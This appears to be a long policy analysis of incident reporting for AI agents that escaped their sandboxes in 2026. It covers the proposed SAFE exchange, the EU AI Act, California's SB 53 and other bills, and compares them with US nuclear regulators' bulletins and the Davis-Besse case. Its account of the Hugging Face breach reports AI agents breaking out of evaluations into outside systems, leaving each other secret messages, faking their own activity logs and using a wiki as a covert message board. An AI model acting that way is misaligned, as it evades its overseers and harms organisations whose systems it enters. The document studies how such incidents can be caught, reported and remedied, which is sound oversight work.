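Under the draft, the duty to report applies regardless of intent. A company can explain that its agent thought it was in a simulation, but this "does not remove the duty to report it". Five days earlier, Anthropic had given much the same explanation for its own break-ins, so the drafters probably had it in mind.

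A member must also keep the evidence. The draft lists nine categories, including the prompts, the record of each step the agent took, the tools it called, the permissions and credentials it held, and any human approvals. A company that deletes its logs every week would have to start keeping them longer before an incident happens.

The clocks come next. Axios gives most of them, and Cybersecurity Dive adds the 72-hour limit for customers.

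| Deadline | What the member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the organisation whose systems the agent affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where security, legal and investigative limits allow |
| 90 days | Give an update on remediation |

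Anthropic found its first three break-ins on Friday, July 24. If these deadlines run from the day of discovery, its confidential report would have been due on July 30, the same day it disclosed the break-ins publicly. The remediation update would have been due on October 22, late enough to include the fourth break-in. The staging is well judged because SAFE asks for little on day four and more on day 90. The Forum has complained that short deadlines in reporting laws often assume the company already knows the root cause, and so produce unreliable reports.

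But these deadlines all apply to the organisation where the incident happened. SAFE would study the reports, look for recurring control failures and publish recommendations. If it recommended closing a particular path to the internet, the other members would have no deadline for doing so, and the draft does not appear to require them to say whether they had the same path open.

The draft offers guidance that organisations can "implement and verify". This could include configurations to copy, rules for detecting an attack, policies that software can enforce directly and reusable tests. The tests are the most promising part, because a member could check whether its fix works without writing the test itself. For example, it could run one against its own sandbox to see whether a request gets out. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes a Microsoft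 tool called RAMPART that turns real incidents into tests and repeats them as the software changes. Repeating the tests would catch a later update that undid the fix.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that tests have limits here. If a model finds and uses access it should not have reached, there may be no patch to issue. The failure is often in the model's behaviour, which can differ from one run to the next. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes accounts of agents that probed a boundary and failed.

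The larger problem is that members that run the test needn't tell anyone the result. "Verify" in the draft seems to mean that a company can satisfy itself, and SAFE would have no way of knowing which members had run the test or which had passed.

### Who would run SAFE, and who has joined

The Alliance would analyse the reports itself, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Linux Foundation says SAFE should be neutral, with people from across the AI industry governing it and no single vendor or part of the industry controlling its findings. Governments could attend as "non-controlling observers". These are good principles, but the Alliance hasn't yet set up a body to apply them.

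Neutrality matters more than usual because several of the drafters sell security products. A finding that companies should buy better monitoring may be correct, but it would be more credible from someone who didn't sell monitoring. Most of NVIDIA's announcement of SAFE lists security tools from Alliance members.

Of the Forum's six companies, only Amazon and Microsoft have joined the Alliance. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had not joined by October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), although OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter that led to the Alliance. So the proposal would bind neither of the companies whose agents prompted it. At a conference in Prague, someone asked Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, whether the Alliance was just symbolic. He answered that its success depended on the participants, and that "hundreds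 and hundreds" of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them.

A long queue shows interest, but it is a weakness in a warning system because a company still waiting to be vetted can have the same hazard as a member. The absence of the biggest developers is worse, since they run the most capable agents and have had the most incidents to report.

The Open Secure AI Alliance does not appear to have adopted the SAFE draft. In early September its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as its current request for comments. The proposal then had no launch date and no way to file a report.

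### Safe harbour and the lawsuit problem

SAFE would require a company to write down within four business days how its agent broke into someone else's systems, and to keep the records that prove it. The draft contains no safe harbour, a legal guarantee that a company won't be punished for what it discloses in good faith, Axios reports. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a commentary from a company that builds AI agents, quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A plaintiff's lawyer could demand the same records, including prompts and logs, in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents. TinyFish expects companies to respond rationally, which presumably means disclosing less.

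The Alliance answers that security people already share information. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". This is weak evidence, because security teams are used to exchanging information about attacks on their own companies. A SAFE report would describe what the company's own agent did to somebody else, which is much harder to disclose. The companies with the most to disclose also weren't in the Alliance to push back.

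Nvidia's Justin Boitano says that SAFE follows NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others send confidential reports. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026) sets out why people use that system. Reports go to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine the people who file them. NASA removes the reporter's name before anyone else sees the report. The FAA waives fines for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it within ten days. People have filed over a million reports, and nobody's identity has leaked. SAFE promises to remove names, but it has no independent body to hold the reports and no waiver.

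Copying the aviation system would not solve SAFE's problem. That system is a good guide to collecting near misses but much less useful for the incidents at the top of SAFE's list. Its waiver excludes accidents, crimes, deliberate violations and repeat offenders, and a successful break-in at another company looks more like an accident than a near miss. The waiver also protects people from a regulator's fines, whereas an AI company may worry more about a private lawsuit. Boitano compares the software around an agent to a flight recorder, but flight recorders mainly serve accident investigators, who have legal powers that SAFE would lack.

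The case for protecting reports is strongest when nobody was hurt. A company that finds an open path to the internet before any agent uses it can close the path without telling anyone, and there is no victim to ask about it. The company gains nothing by reporting the path, and the report may look bad in court after the next incident. Without some protection, most of these reports will never be written, so a rule that preserves everyone's right to use them would achieve very little.

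Legal protection for reports can also shield negligence. A developer that ignored an obvious fault for a year could report itself three days after an incident, then argue that a court couldn't consider the facts in the report. This would hurt the victims, who had no say in how the developer tested its agents. Hugging Face has been a victim and helped write the draft, so it's not surprising that the draft preserves the rights of affected parties. OpenAI and Anthropic also published detailed accounts of their incidents without any safe harbour from SAFE, which suggests companies can be candid about serious events when the victim will find out anyway.

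The two sides are partly arguing about different documents. A legislature could protect the report a company writes for the exchange, and its answer to an alert, while leaving the underlying logs open to a court as before. Reporting would then leave the company no worse off, and victims could still get any evidence they could have had without the report. The aviation exclusions suggest sensible limits, such as no protection for deliberate conduct or for a second offence. It would also make sense for a company to lose its protection if it received an alert about the same hazard and did nothing, which the issuer's records would make easy to prove.

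### Antitrust

Competitors who share information also risk violating antitrust law, which restricts rivals from coordinating in ways that reduce competition. Discussing what each company's next model can do, or when it will be safe to release, comes close to such coordination. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance. In the *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director nevertheless asked Congress in June for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under existing antitrust and export control law. He also asked when information that companies volunteer to a government agency might become public.

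A warning about one faulty proxy setting should carry little antitrust risk, since it reveals almost nothing about anyone's products. The action an alert requires could carry more. If an alert told six rivals to stop using a particular contractor until it had fixed its test environments, the contractor might call that a boycott. If it told them all to pause a type of training, customers might call it an agreement to restrict supply. Lawyers could probably defend both in an emergency, but few companies would want to be the test case. This is a reason to have someone other than a competitor issue the alert and judge companies' responses. The same applies to inspections, because an engineer who checks a rival's sandbox will also see other parts of the rival's systems.

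### Whether sharing has to be voluntary

Fear of penalties is only one of the Forum's reasons for opposing broad mandatory reporting. Another is that if the law defines an incident loosely, companies will interpret the definition differently, and authorities will receive many reports they can't compare and struggle to find the serious ones. The Forum also warns against rules that would require a company to tell the government about any problem it shares with a rival. The company's lawyers would then want to approve every message, and the engineers would stop sending them. Meserole adds that building on existing channels will be faster than setting up new institutions. He has a point, since the Forum's six members took a year to agree on terms even with a staff and lawyers devoted to the job, and SAFE has yet to open.

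The reply is that under voluntary sharing, a Forum member that reads a warning and does nothing looks the same as one that fixed the fault overnight. A month without warnings could mean that members found nothing or that they didn't share what they found. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases, and it's not clear that the Forum can either.

The Forum is right about vague reporting triggers, but a duty to answer an alert has a precise trigger. The duty starts when a named organisation receives a particular alert on a particular day, so nobody has to interpret a definition of "incident" to know whether it applies. The issuer could still create too much noise by sending an alert for every trivial fault, but it can control that.

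The Forum could keep every jailbreak secret and still ask its members to answer each warning. The nuclear industry's peer body, for example, keeps much of its work private but sends inspectors to its members. The Forum could then publish how many warnings went out, how many members replied and how long the fixes took.

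## What European and US state AI laws do with an incident report

The European Union and some US states require companies to report certain AI incidents. A European authority can then order the reporting company to fix or withdraw its system, while California's emergency office reviews the report and may pass it to other officials. None of these laws appears to require anyone to warn a rival developer that may have the same hazard, and a rival that does hear about it has no duty to respond.

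### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts many of its duties on high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product. Under Article 73, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where it happened. An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

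- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been disrupted, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The provider may submit an incomplete first report.

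The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could spoil a later study of the causes. This is a good rule for AI because a developer can replace a model overnight, leaving investigators without the original to examine.

The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Under the EU's general law on market surveillance, these can include a withdrawal or recall. It must also notify the European Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. It uses the same procedure as for other dangerous products, so authorities in other member states should find out as well, but other providers are not among the recipients.

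Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but its duty to report probably binds nobody yet, because no system is high-risk in law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, left Article 73 in place but postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and from August 2, 2028 to regulated products.

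The Commission is also late with its guidance, which was due by August 2025. It published a draft that September, but the final version had still not appeared in late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The draft includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes one example, in which an AI credit score wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a lender then refuses the loan.

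But the draft would count only harm that arises when people use a system as intended or in a way the provider could reasonably have foreseen. An agent that breaks out of its test environment isn't obviously being used as intended, although after the summer of 2026 a provider would struggle to call such a breakout unforeseeable.

### Corrective action and records

Article 20 is the closest the Act comes to an alert. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, importers and deployers (the organisations that use the system), so the warning reaches organisations that have had no incident.

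However, the notice reaches only those that handle or use that one company's system. If another provider's product has the same flaw, the notice doesn't reach that provider or its customers. Article 20 also doesn't require deployers to reply, and a provider that sends the notice has done its duty even if recipients ignore it.

Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority (Hennis, 2026, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*). This is sensible because the provider is usually the only one able to investigate the model. It also makes the provider the only party likely to know that several customers have had the same problem.

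Article 18 requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation, which mostly describes how they built it, for ten years. Article 19 requires them to keep the system's automatic logs, which would show what an agent did, for at least six months. Anthropic's experience suggests that six months is too short. It discovered its January break-in in August at the earliest, and by then a company that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the evidence.

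Articles 18, 19, 20 and 26 are all in the postponed part of the Act.

### The Code of Practice's timetable

The models behind the 2026 escapes fall mainly under Article 55, which already applies. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

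Article 55 leaves the details to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can sign the Code or find another way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed it. The Code's ninth commitment deals with serious incidents, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the deadlines:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
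| First report: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| First report: serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| First report: death of a person | 10 days |
| First report: serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Updates | Every 4 weeks until the incident is resolved |
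| Final report | Within 60 days of resolution |

The five-day category matters most for escaped agents, and the AI Act's list of serious outcomes has no counterpart to it. A company that has signed the Code has therefore agreed to report a wider range of incidents than Article 73 would require for a high-risk system.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Signatories must also watch news reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of problems, and must give users and outsiders a clear way to report incidents. The channel for outsiders would have been useful to Hugging Face in 2026, when it detected and shut out an unknown agent days before OpenAI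 realised whose it was.

A developer that follows the news for this purpose will also read about its rivals' incidents, but the commitment's reporting steps don't require it to check whether it has the same fault. Anthropic did so voluntarily in July.

The updates are the best feature of the timetable. Under most reporting laws, a company can file one report and then say nothing more, but a signatory with an open incident must update the AI Office every four weeks, and reporting no change becomes a little more embarrassing each time. The Code also requires signatories to keep the related documents, so an inspector could compare the updates with what the company knew when it wrote them.

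### Who decides that an incident is resolved

The updates stop when the incident is resolved, and the final report is due within 60 days of that. The timetable gives no one but the provider a role in deciding when an incident is resolved, so presumably the provider decides and the AI Office learns of it afterwards. This is like letting the provider close its own tracked alert, although a regulator receives the reasons.

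The company has a motive to declare an incident resolved early, since this ends the monthly letters. Allowing 60 days after that declaration for the final report gives some protection. If Anthropic had declared its three break-ins resolved on July 30, the day it published them, its final report would have been due on September 28. By then it had found the fourth break-in, which a report with a shorter deadline could have missed.

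The Commission can check what a company reports. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, get access to the models and require recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers are discretionary, and nothing in the timetable requires an official to confirm that the fix works before follow-up ends.

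The Omnibus sets out a much fuller procedure for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office is now the only supervisor of these systems, with some exceptions, such as those in regulated products. Providers of high-risk systems in this group will send serious-incident reports to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to a national authority.

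When the AI Office suspects that a provider has broken the Act, it can open an investigation. Its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It can order the company to preserve data, and it can bring in outside experts and auditors. The case can then end in three ways:

1. The company offers commitments. The AI Office makes them binding and declares that it has no further grounds for action.
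2. The AI Office finds that the company has broken the Act and orders it to comply by a set date. The company must describe what it has done once it has done it.
3. The AI Office finds no grounds for such a decision and formally closes the case.

A company that doesn't comply with an order may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The AI Office can also reopen a case it closed in return for commitments if the facts change materially, or if the company breaks those commitments or supplied incomplete or misleading information. The Office must publish its decisions, including the company's name.

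This is probably the most complete closing procedure in any AI law so far, with a named decision-maker, a deadline, powers of inspection and a way to reopen cases. The reopening rule would be useful for statements like Anthropic's July account, which was honest but incomplete.

This procedure still differs from closing a hazard alert. The AI Office decides whether one company has complied with the Act, and a company can comply while the hazard remains. The company describes its own fix, which the AI Office may inspect but does not have to. The procedure also starts from a suspicion that someone broke the law, so it would not help with a fault that nobody was to blame for. Other developers could learn from a published decision, as Anthropic learned from OpenAI's post, but only at the end of a legal process that may take a year or more.

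The AI Office's powers expire five years after an infringement ends, so a company that expects to defend its account of an incident would be wise to keep its evidence at least that long, even if the law lets it delete its logs sooner.

### California

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models (the most powerful ones) to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Members of the public can also submit reports.

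The report can be brief. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists its contents as the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. The firm's list does not include a root cause, corrective action or later update. A developer could send a one-page report and hear nothing more, and months later the state would not know whether the developer had fixed the problem.

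The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports. It or the state's attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The law does not list developers among the recipients. From January 1, 2027, the office must also publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. An engineer at another company would therefore wait about eleven months to read about a hazard from February 2026, and would see it only as part of a total.

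The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist or a competitor can't use that law to obtain them. The exemption should make companies more candid, but it doesn't by itself protect the reports from discovery in a lawsuit.

Attorneys general can enforce SB 53 with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failure to report, according to the law firm O'Melveny. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, which would still have been small for companies that earn billions of dollars a year. The law doesn't seem to let the Office of Emergency Services order a developer to repair anything, so the office has no repair order to close.

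### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and said it was based on California's SB 53. CalMatters (2025) reported at the time that legislators would substantially rewrite it to match California's wording. Its reporting deadline, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives as 72 hours, differs from California's. The Act also creates an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. A dedicated office may make more use of reports than California's emergency agency, which also handles wildfires, but DIGIT's duties involve only the state and the company that reports.

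*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the Act will miss many incidents because it defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. A model that was cheap to train can do serious damage if someone gives it tools and lets it run unsupervised. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't see what happens to it and so has nothing to report. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to the whole supply chain. Alerts would also have to go to the whole chain, since the organisations running a faulty agent may never have dealt with the company that trained it.

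Illinois's frontier developer law, SB 315, relies on audits. An auditor might well notice that a developer never finished a repair, but only if the auditor has a list of repairs to check, which a record of past alerts would provide.

Congress may override all three state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits and incident reports from large developers and stop states from imposing their own. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a 72-hour reporting deadline and four triggers for a report, three of which apply even if no harm has occurred. The post also warns that the bill doesn't tie its ban on state laws to its own reporting duties. If a court struck down the federal duties, the ban could survive and leave no rules in place.

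The bill would let the secretary of commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. Such an order could force a developer to act, but it is far too drastic for most hazards, such as a test proxy with the wrong setting.

The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Other proposals include a draft bill from Representative Moran and the draft Great American AI Act, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says could also override the three state laws.

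### The Hugging Face breach as a test

OpenAI's agents broke into another company in the first year that any of these laws applied, and the laws differed widely in how they treated the event.

In California, OpenAI did not have to report the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons. The law mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

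The harm requirement was partly a late compromise. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) records amendments that narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The law also sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far above the harm from a break-in at a technology company.

One reporting trigger, dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, doesn't require an injury. OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which might have counted if it had happened outside an evaluation. Excluding evaluations is reasonable while the test stays contained, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and a careful developer would otherwise have to file frequent reports about its own testing. But the exclusion makes much less sense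 once the agents have left the test and are inside somebody else's servers.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual outside audits. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, but OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

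OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI. The breach seems to fit the Code's five-day category. OpenAI learned on July 20 that the agents were its own, so if that category applies, its first report was due by July 25.

GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. No incident-reporting law required the public post that prompted Anthropic's search, so OpenAI could have met every deadline without Anthropic learning anything.

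OpenAI voluntarily allowed some of the missing work, but not the part that would help show whether the incident could be closed. METR and Redwood Research, the independent groups it let in, agreed at its request not to study how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their access covered 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, though OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation, which may get further because he can ask questions without OpenAI's permission.

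### How wide the trigger should be

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses, because people can learn as much about a system from a failure that harms nobody as from one that causes harm. A recent example is what OpenAI calls the wiki incident. In May 2026, a group of its agents used several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this in September, after Reuters reported it. Reuters also found that company officials had known for weeks.

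Hennis compares the event with the AI Act's list of serious outcomes and concludes that it does not qualify. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and odd posts on an abandoned wiki are not serious harm to property. He is surely right about the law. But two months later, agents that coordinated through a message board attacked Hugging Face. An official who had read about the wiki in May might have asked how the agents had reached the internet and whether they could do it again.

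That assumes OpenAI understood in May what its agents were doing, which isn't clear, and that the official would have seen the importance of one strange report among many. Defenders of narrow triggers doubt the second assumption. The Office of Emergency Services says SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The Frontier Model Forum has made a similar objection to loose definitions of incidents.

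Some evidence supports limiting mandatory reports to serious harm. Under the Commission's draft guidance, an incident or malfunction can be a misclassification, a sharp drop in accuracy or a period of downtime, and all of these would be reportable without the requirement of serious harm. Anthropic's wider search of its records found nothing else as severe as the break-ins in 9.2 million flagged transcripts. A law that required reports of anything suspicious would have produced more reports than any agency could read.

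The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a reporting trigger can be both broad and precise. A legislature could drop the harm requirement and require a report whenever an agent gets into an outside system without permission or gets past a control meant to contain it. Both are fairly definite events. Based on what the companies have disclosed, this rule would have produced perhaps a few dozen reports in 2026, including one about the wiki. A small office could handle that many, though the number would rise as more companies run agents and start looking for escapes.

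Even this trigger would not cover a hazard that has not yet led to any event, such as an unused path to the internet. It is hard to see how a law could compel companies to report every such fault, since most are trivial and engineers fix several a day. An authority will have to rely on people to report these hazards voluntarily.

Requiring reports of more kinds of events would also achieve little unless the law changed what happens to the reports. If California required near-miss reports, the Office of Emergency Services would hold more confidential reports, but the developers who most needed to read them would still not be among the permitted recipients.

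## The US nuclear regulator's bulletins and generic letters

When one American nuclear power plant finds a fault, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can write to every other plant that may have it and require each one to answer under oath. No AI regulator does this yet. The NRC also licenses the plants, can order them to shut down, and keeps inspectors at all of them. An AI alert system is unlikely to start with powers like these.

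The NRC's warnings still did not stop acid from eating through the steel lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. Between 1980 and early 2002, the NRC issued 17 notices about leaks and corrosion of this kind. Plants had to answer some of them, and the NRC closed the two most relevant without confirming that Davis-Besse had fixed anything.

### Notices and orders

The NRC calls its notices generic communications because each one goes to a whole class of licensees, the companies that hold its licences. The *Audit of NRC's Generic Communications Program* (2005), by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, compares the four kinds of notice with the orders that the NRC can also issue.

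| Document | Main use | What a licensee must do |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Passing on recent operating experience | Nothing formal, though the NRC expects licensees to consider whether it applies to them |
| Regulatory issue summary | Explaining the NRC's positions, inviting plants to join voluntary schemes | Nothing, since any reply is voluntary |
| Generic letter | Asking for information or action on a technical problem | Usually answer in writing |
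| Bulletin | Asking for information or action on a serious and urgent problem | Answer in writing |
| Order | Changing, suspending or revoking a licence, or stopping an activity | Obey |

The NRC cannot impose a new requirement through any notice, however urgent. Even in a bulletin, it can only request work, and a licensee that responds by declining to do that work breaks no rule. When the Inspector General's auditors wrote in a draft that the agency might be unable to "enforce" its requests, NRC staff replied that there was nothing to enforce, and the auditors changed the word to "pursue".

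The NRC has to issue an order to compel a repair, and it has been reluctant to use the strongest kind, a shutdown order. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, the NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once in 28 years. It did so in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania.

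### Answering under oath

The NRC's authority to require responses to a bulletin comes from a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(f). When the Commission asks, a licensee must submit written statements under oath or affirmation so that the Commission can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. The NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for Collection of Information Under Oath or Affirmation* says that if staff identify a possible hazard at one plant or a series of plants, they can demand the information they need to judge whether it is serious enough for an order.

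An advantage of this arrangement is that the NRC can write to plants before it knows the right repair, or even which plants have the fault. Each operator has to examine its own equipment and sign a statement about it under oath, which the NRC may use to take away the plant's licence. Answering "not affected" is therefore riskier than it would be in an e-mail. Inspectors can also compare the dated statement with the equipment years later.

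It is still the licensee's own account, though. Licensees must give the NRC complete and accurate information, and GAO reports that in 2004 the NRC could fine them up to $120,000 per violation per day. In the 2003 fiscal year, the NRC proposed fines totalling $120,000 against two power plant licensees for incomplete or inaccurate information. A company that runs a reactor can afford that, so the real deterrent is presumably the threat to its licence.

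### From draft to closeout letter

A generic letter begins when NRC staff, who monitor events and data from the plants, see a problem that other plants may share. They discuss it with the industry and the public before sending a letter. An internal committee then checks whether the letter would amount to a backfit, a change that the regulator imposes on an existing plant. The NRC may normally impose a backfit only if it makes the public substantially safer and the gain justifies the cost, although it can skip that test when a plant needs the change to comply with existing rules or to protect the public adequately. A separate advisory committee on reactor safety may review the technical case. Recipients do not have to reply unless the request has a control number from the White House budget office.

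The NRC can issue an urgent bulletin more quickly, without public comment or prior review by the internal committee (Gillespie, 2003, *Generic Communications Overview*, NRC slides).

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, managers in the NRC's security office decided that the formal process took too long and began sending plants "safeguards advisories" without going through it. The Inspector General's auditors looked at 65 security advisories and found that 40% requested action and 14% contained what looked like requirements. None of the safeguards advisories carried the control number, so licensees had a legal basis for ignoring them, and the office may have lost the power to insist on a reply. An issuer of alerts needs a fast route that its lawyers have approved in advance, because otherwise its staff will improvise one in an emergency.

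Once the licensees have answered, the NRC's project manager for each plant makes sure the plant has adequately addressed the request. The agency may also write a temporary instruction telling its inspectors what to check at the plants. Finally, the project manager sends a closeout letter.

The NRC sometimes closes a notice for a plant before checking the plant's work. Its handbook for project managers says that staff intentionally do not review the answers to some bulletins and generic letters in detail. The project manager must then warn the licensee that an inspection may follow, and the NRC closes the notice largely on the basis that it will later inspect every plant or a sample. This is reasonable if the inspections happen, but at the time of Davis-Besse a temporary instruction for inspections was optional, even for a bulletin, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation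 Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*.

The NRC did have a procedure that required verified closure. Under its Generic Issues Program, staff had to confirm that licensees had carried out the corrective action and then assess whether it had worked. But analysing an issue could take a year or more, and the inspections came after that. The NRC identified between 19 and 56 new generic issues in most years from 1983 to 1991, and an average of 3.4 a year over the next decade. Because the procedure was so slow, staff seem to have got into the habit of sending a notice instead, which did not require these checks.

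### Generic Letter 88-05

Davis-Besse is a pressurised-water reactor, in which water at high pressure carries heat away from the nuclear fuel. The water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which helps control the reaction. The vessel that holds the fuel has a lid, called the vessel head, made of carbon steel more than six inches thick with a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through the head and contain the control rods.

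Boric acid can corrode carbon steel. Engineers expected leaking water to flash into steam on the hot head and leave dry crystals, which do little harm. But tests showed that acid that stays wet could corrode as much as four inches of steel a year.

In 1987 two other plants, Turkey Point in Florida and Salem in New Jersey, found corrosion on their vessel heads. The NRC described both cases in supplements to an information notice, which did not require plants to act. The next year it issued Generic Letter 88-05, which asked operators of pressurised-water reactors to set up programmes for controlling boric acid corrosion. The letter left out the details about vessel heads, which were the most relevant facts.

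Davis-Besse responded with a programme. NRC staff and contractors then audited the programmes at ten plants, a step many issuers would not take. They read the documents, talked to employees and walked through the accessible areas. They rated two programmes good and eight, including Davis-Besse's, satisfactory. They recommended that Davis-Besse formally train the people who looked for leaks and keep written records of their findings.

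The NRC did not check whether the plant had done either, and the plant could later find no evidence that it had. The NRC closed the letter without issuing a temporary instruction. In 1991 it wrote a standing procedure for inspecting these corrosion programmes, but it never used the procedure at Davis-Besse and cancelled it ten years later because inspectors rarely used it anywhere.

The agency had another chance in 1999, when it learned that boric acid had corroded several bolts on a valve at Davis-Besse. It cited the company for a violation, and the company agreed to improve its programme. Inspectors reviewed the company's completed and planned actions and judged them adequate. According to GAO, NRC officials said they never inspected the remaining actions because they assumed the company had carried them out.

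### Building on an unchecked fix

In 1991 the Bugey plant in France found a cracked nozzle in one of its vessel heads. American plants used the same nickel alloy, so the NRC asked what a leaking nozzle might do to the head. The industry argued that workers would see boric acid during regular inspections long before the damage became dangerous. The NRC agreed in 1993, relying on the inspection programmes that plants had set up in response to Generic Letter 88-05. Neither the NRC nor the industry had confirmed that those programmes could catch such a leak.

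The most important lesson of the case for designers of alert systems may be that an unchecked fix can leave one hazard in place and delay work on the next. Engineers who believe the record may count the fix as a safeguard when they judge the next hazard, and conclude that it can wait.

The French regulator instead required plants to remove the insulation and inspect the whole head at every refuelling, and to use tests that could find a crack before it leaked. Operators had to test more often once they found signs of cracking, and many found it cheaper to buy a new head. The NRC only recommended that the American industry consider better leak detectors, and no American plant installed them. The agency told GAO, however, that such systems could not detect leaks as small as those a cracked nozzle may produce.

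The NRC returned to the subject in 1997, asking plants in Generic Letter 97-01 how they planned to monitor their nozzles for cracks. Groups of plant owners replied that July on behalf of their members. The group that included Davis-Besse expected members to inspect their reactor vessel heads more closely and to clean off old deposits so that a new leak would show. It left these expectations out of its reply to the NRC, and Davis-Besse met neither effectively.

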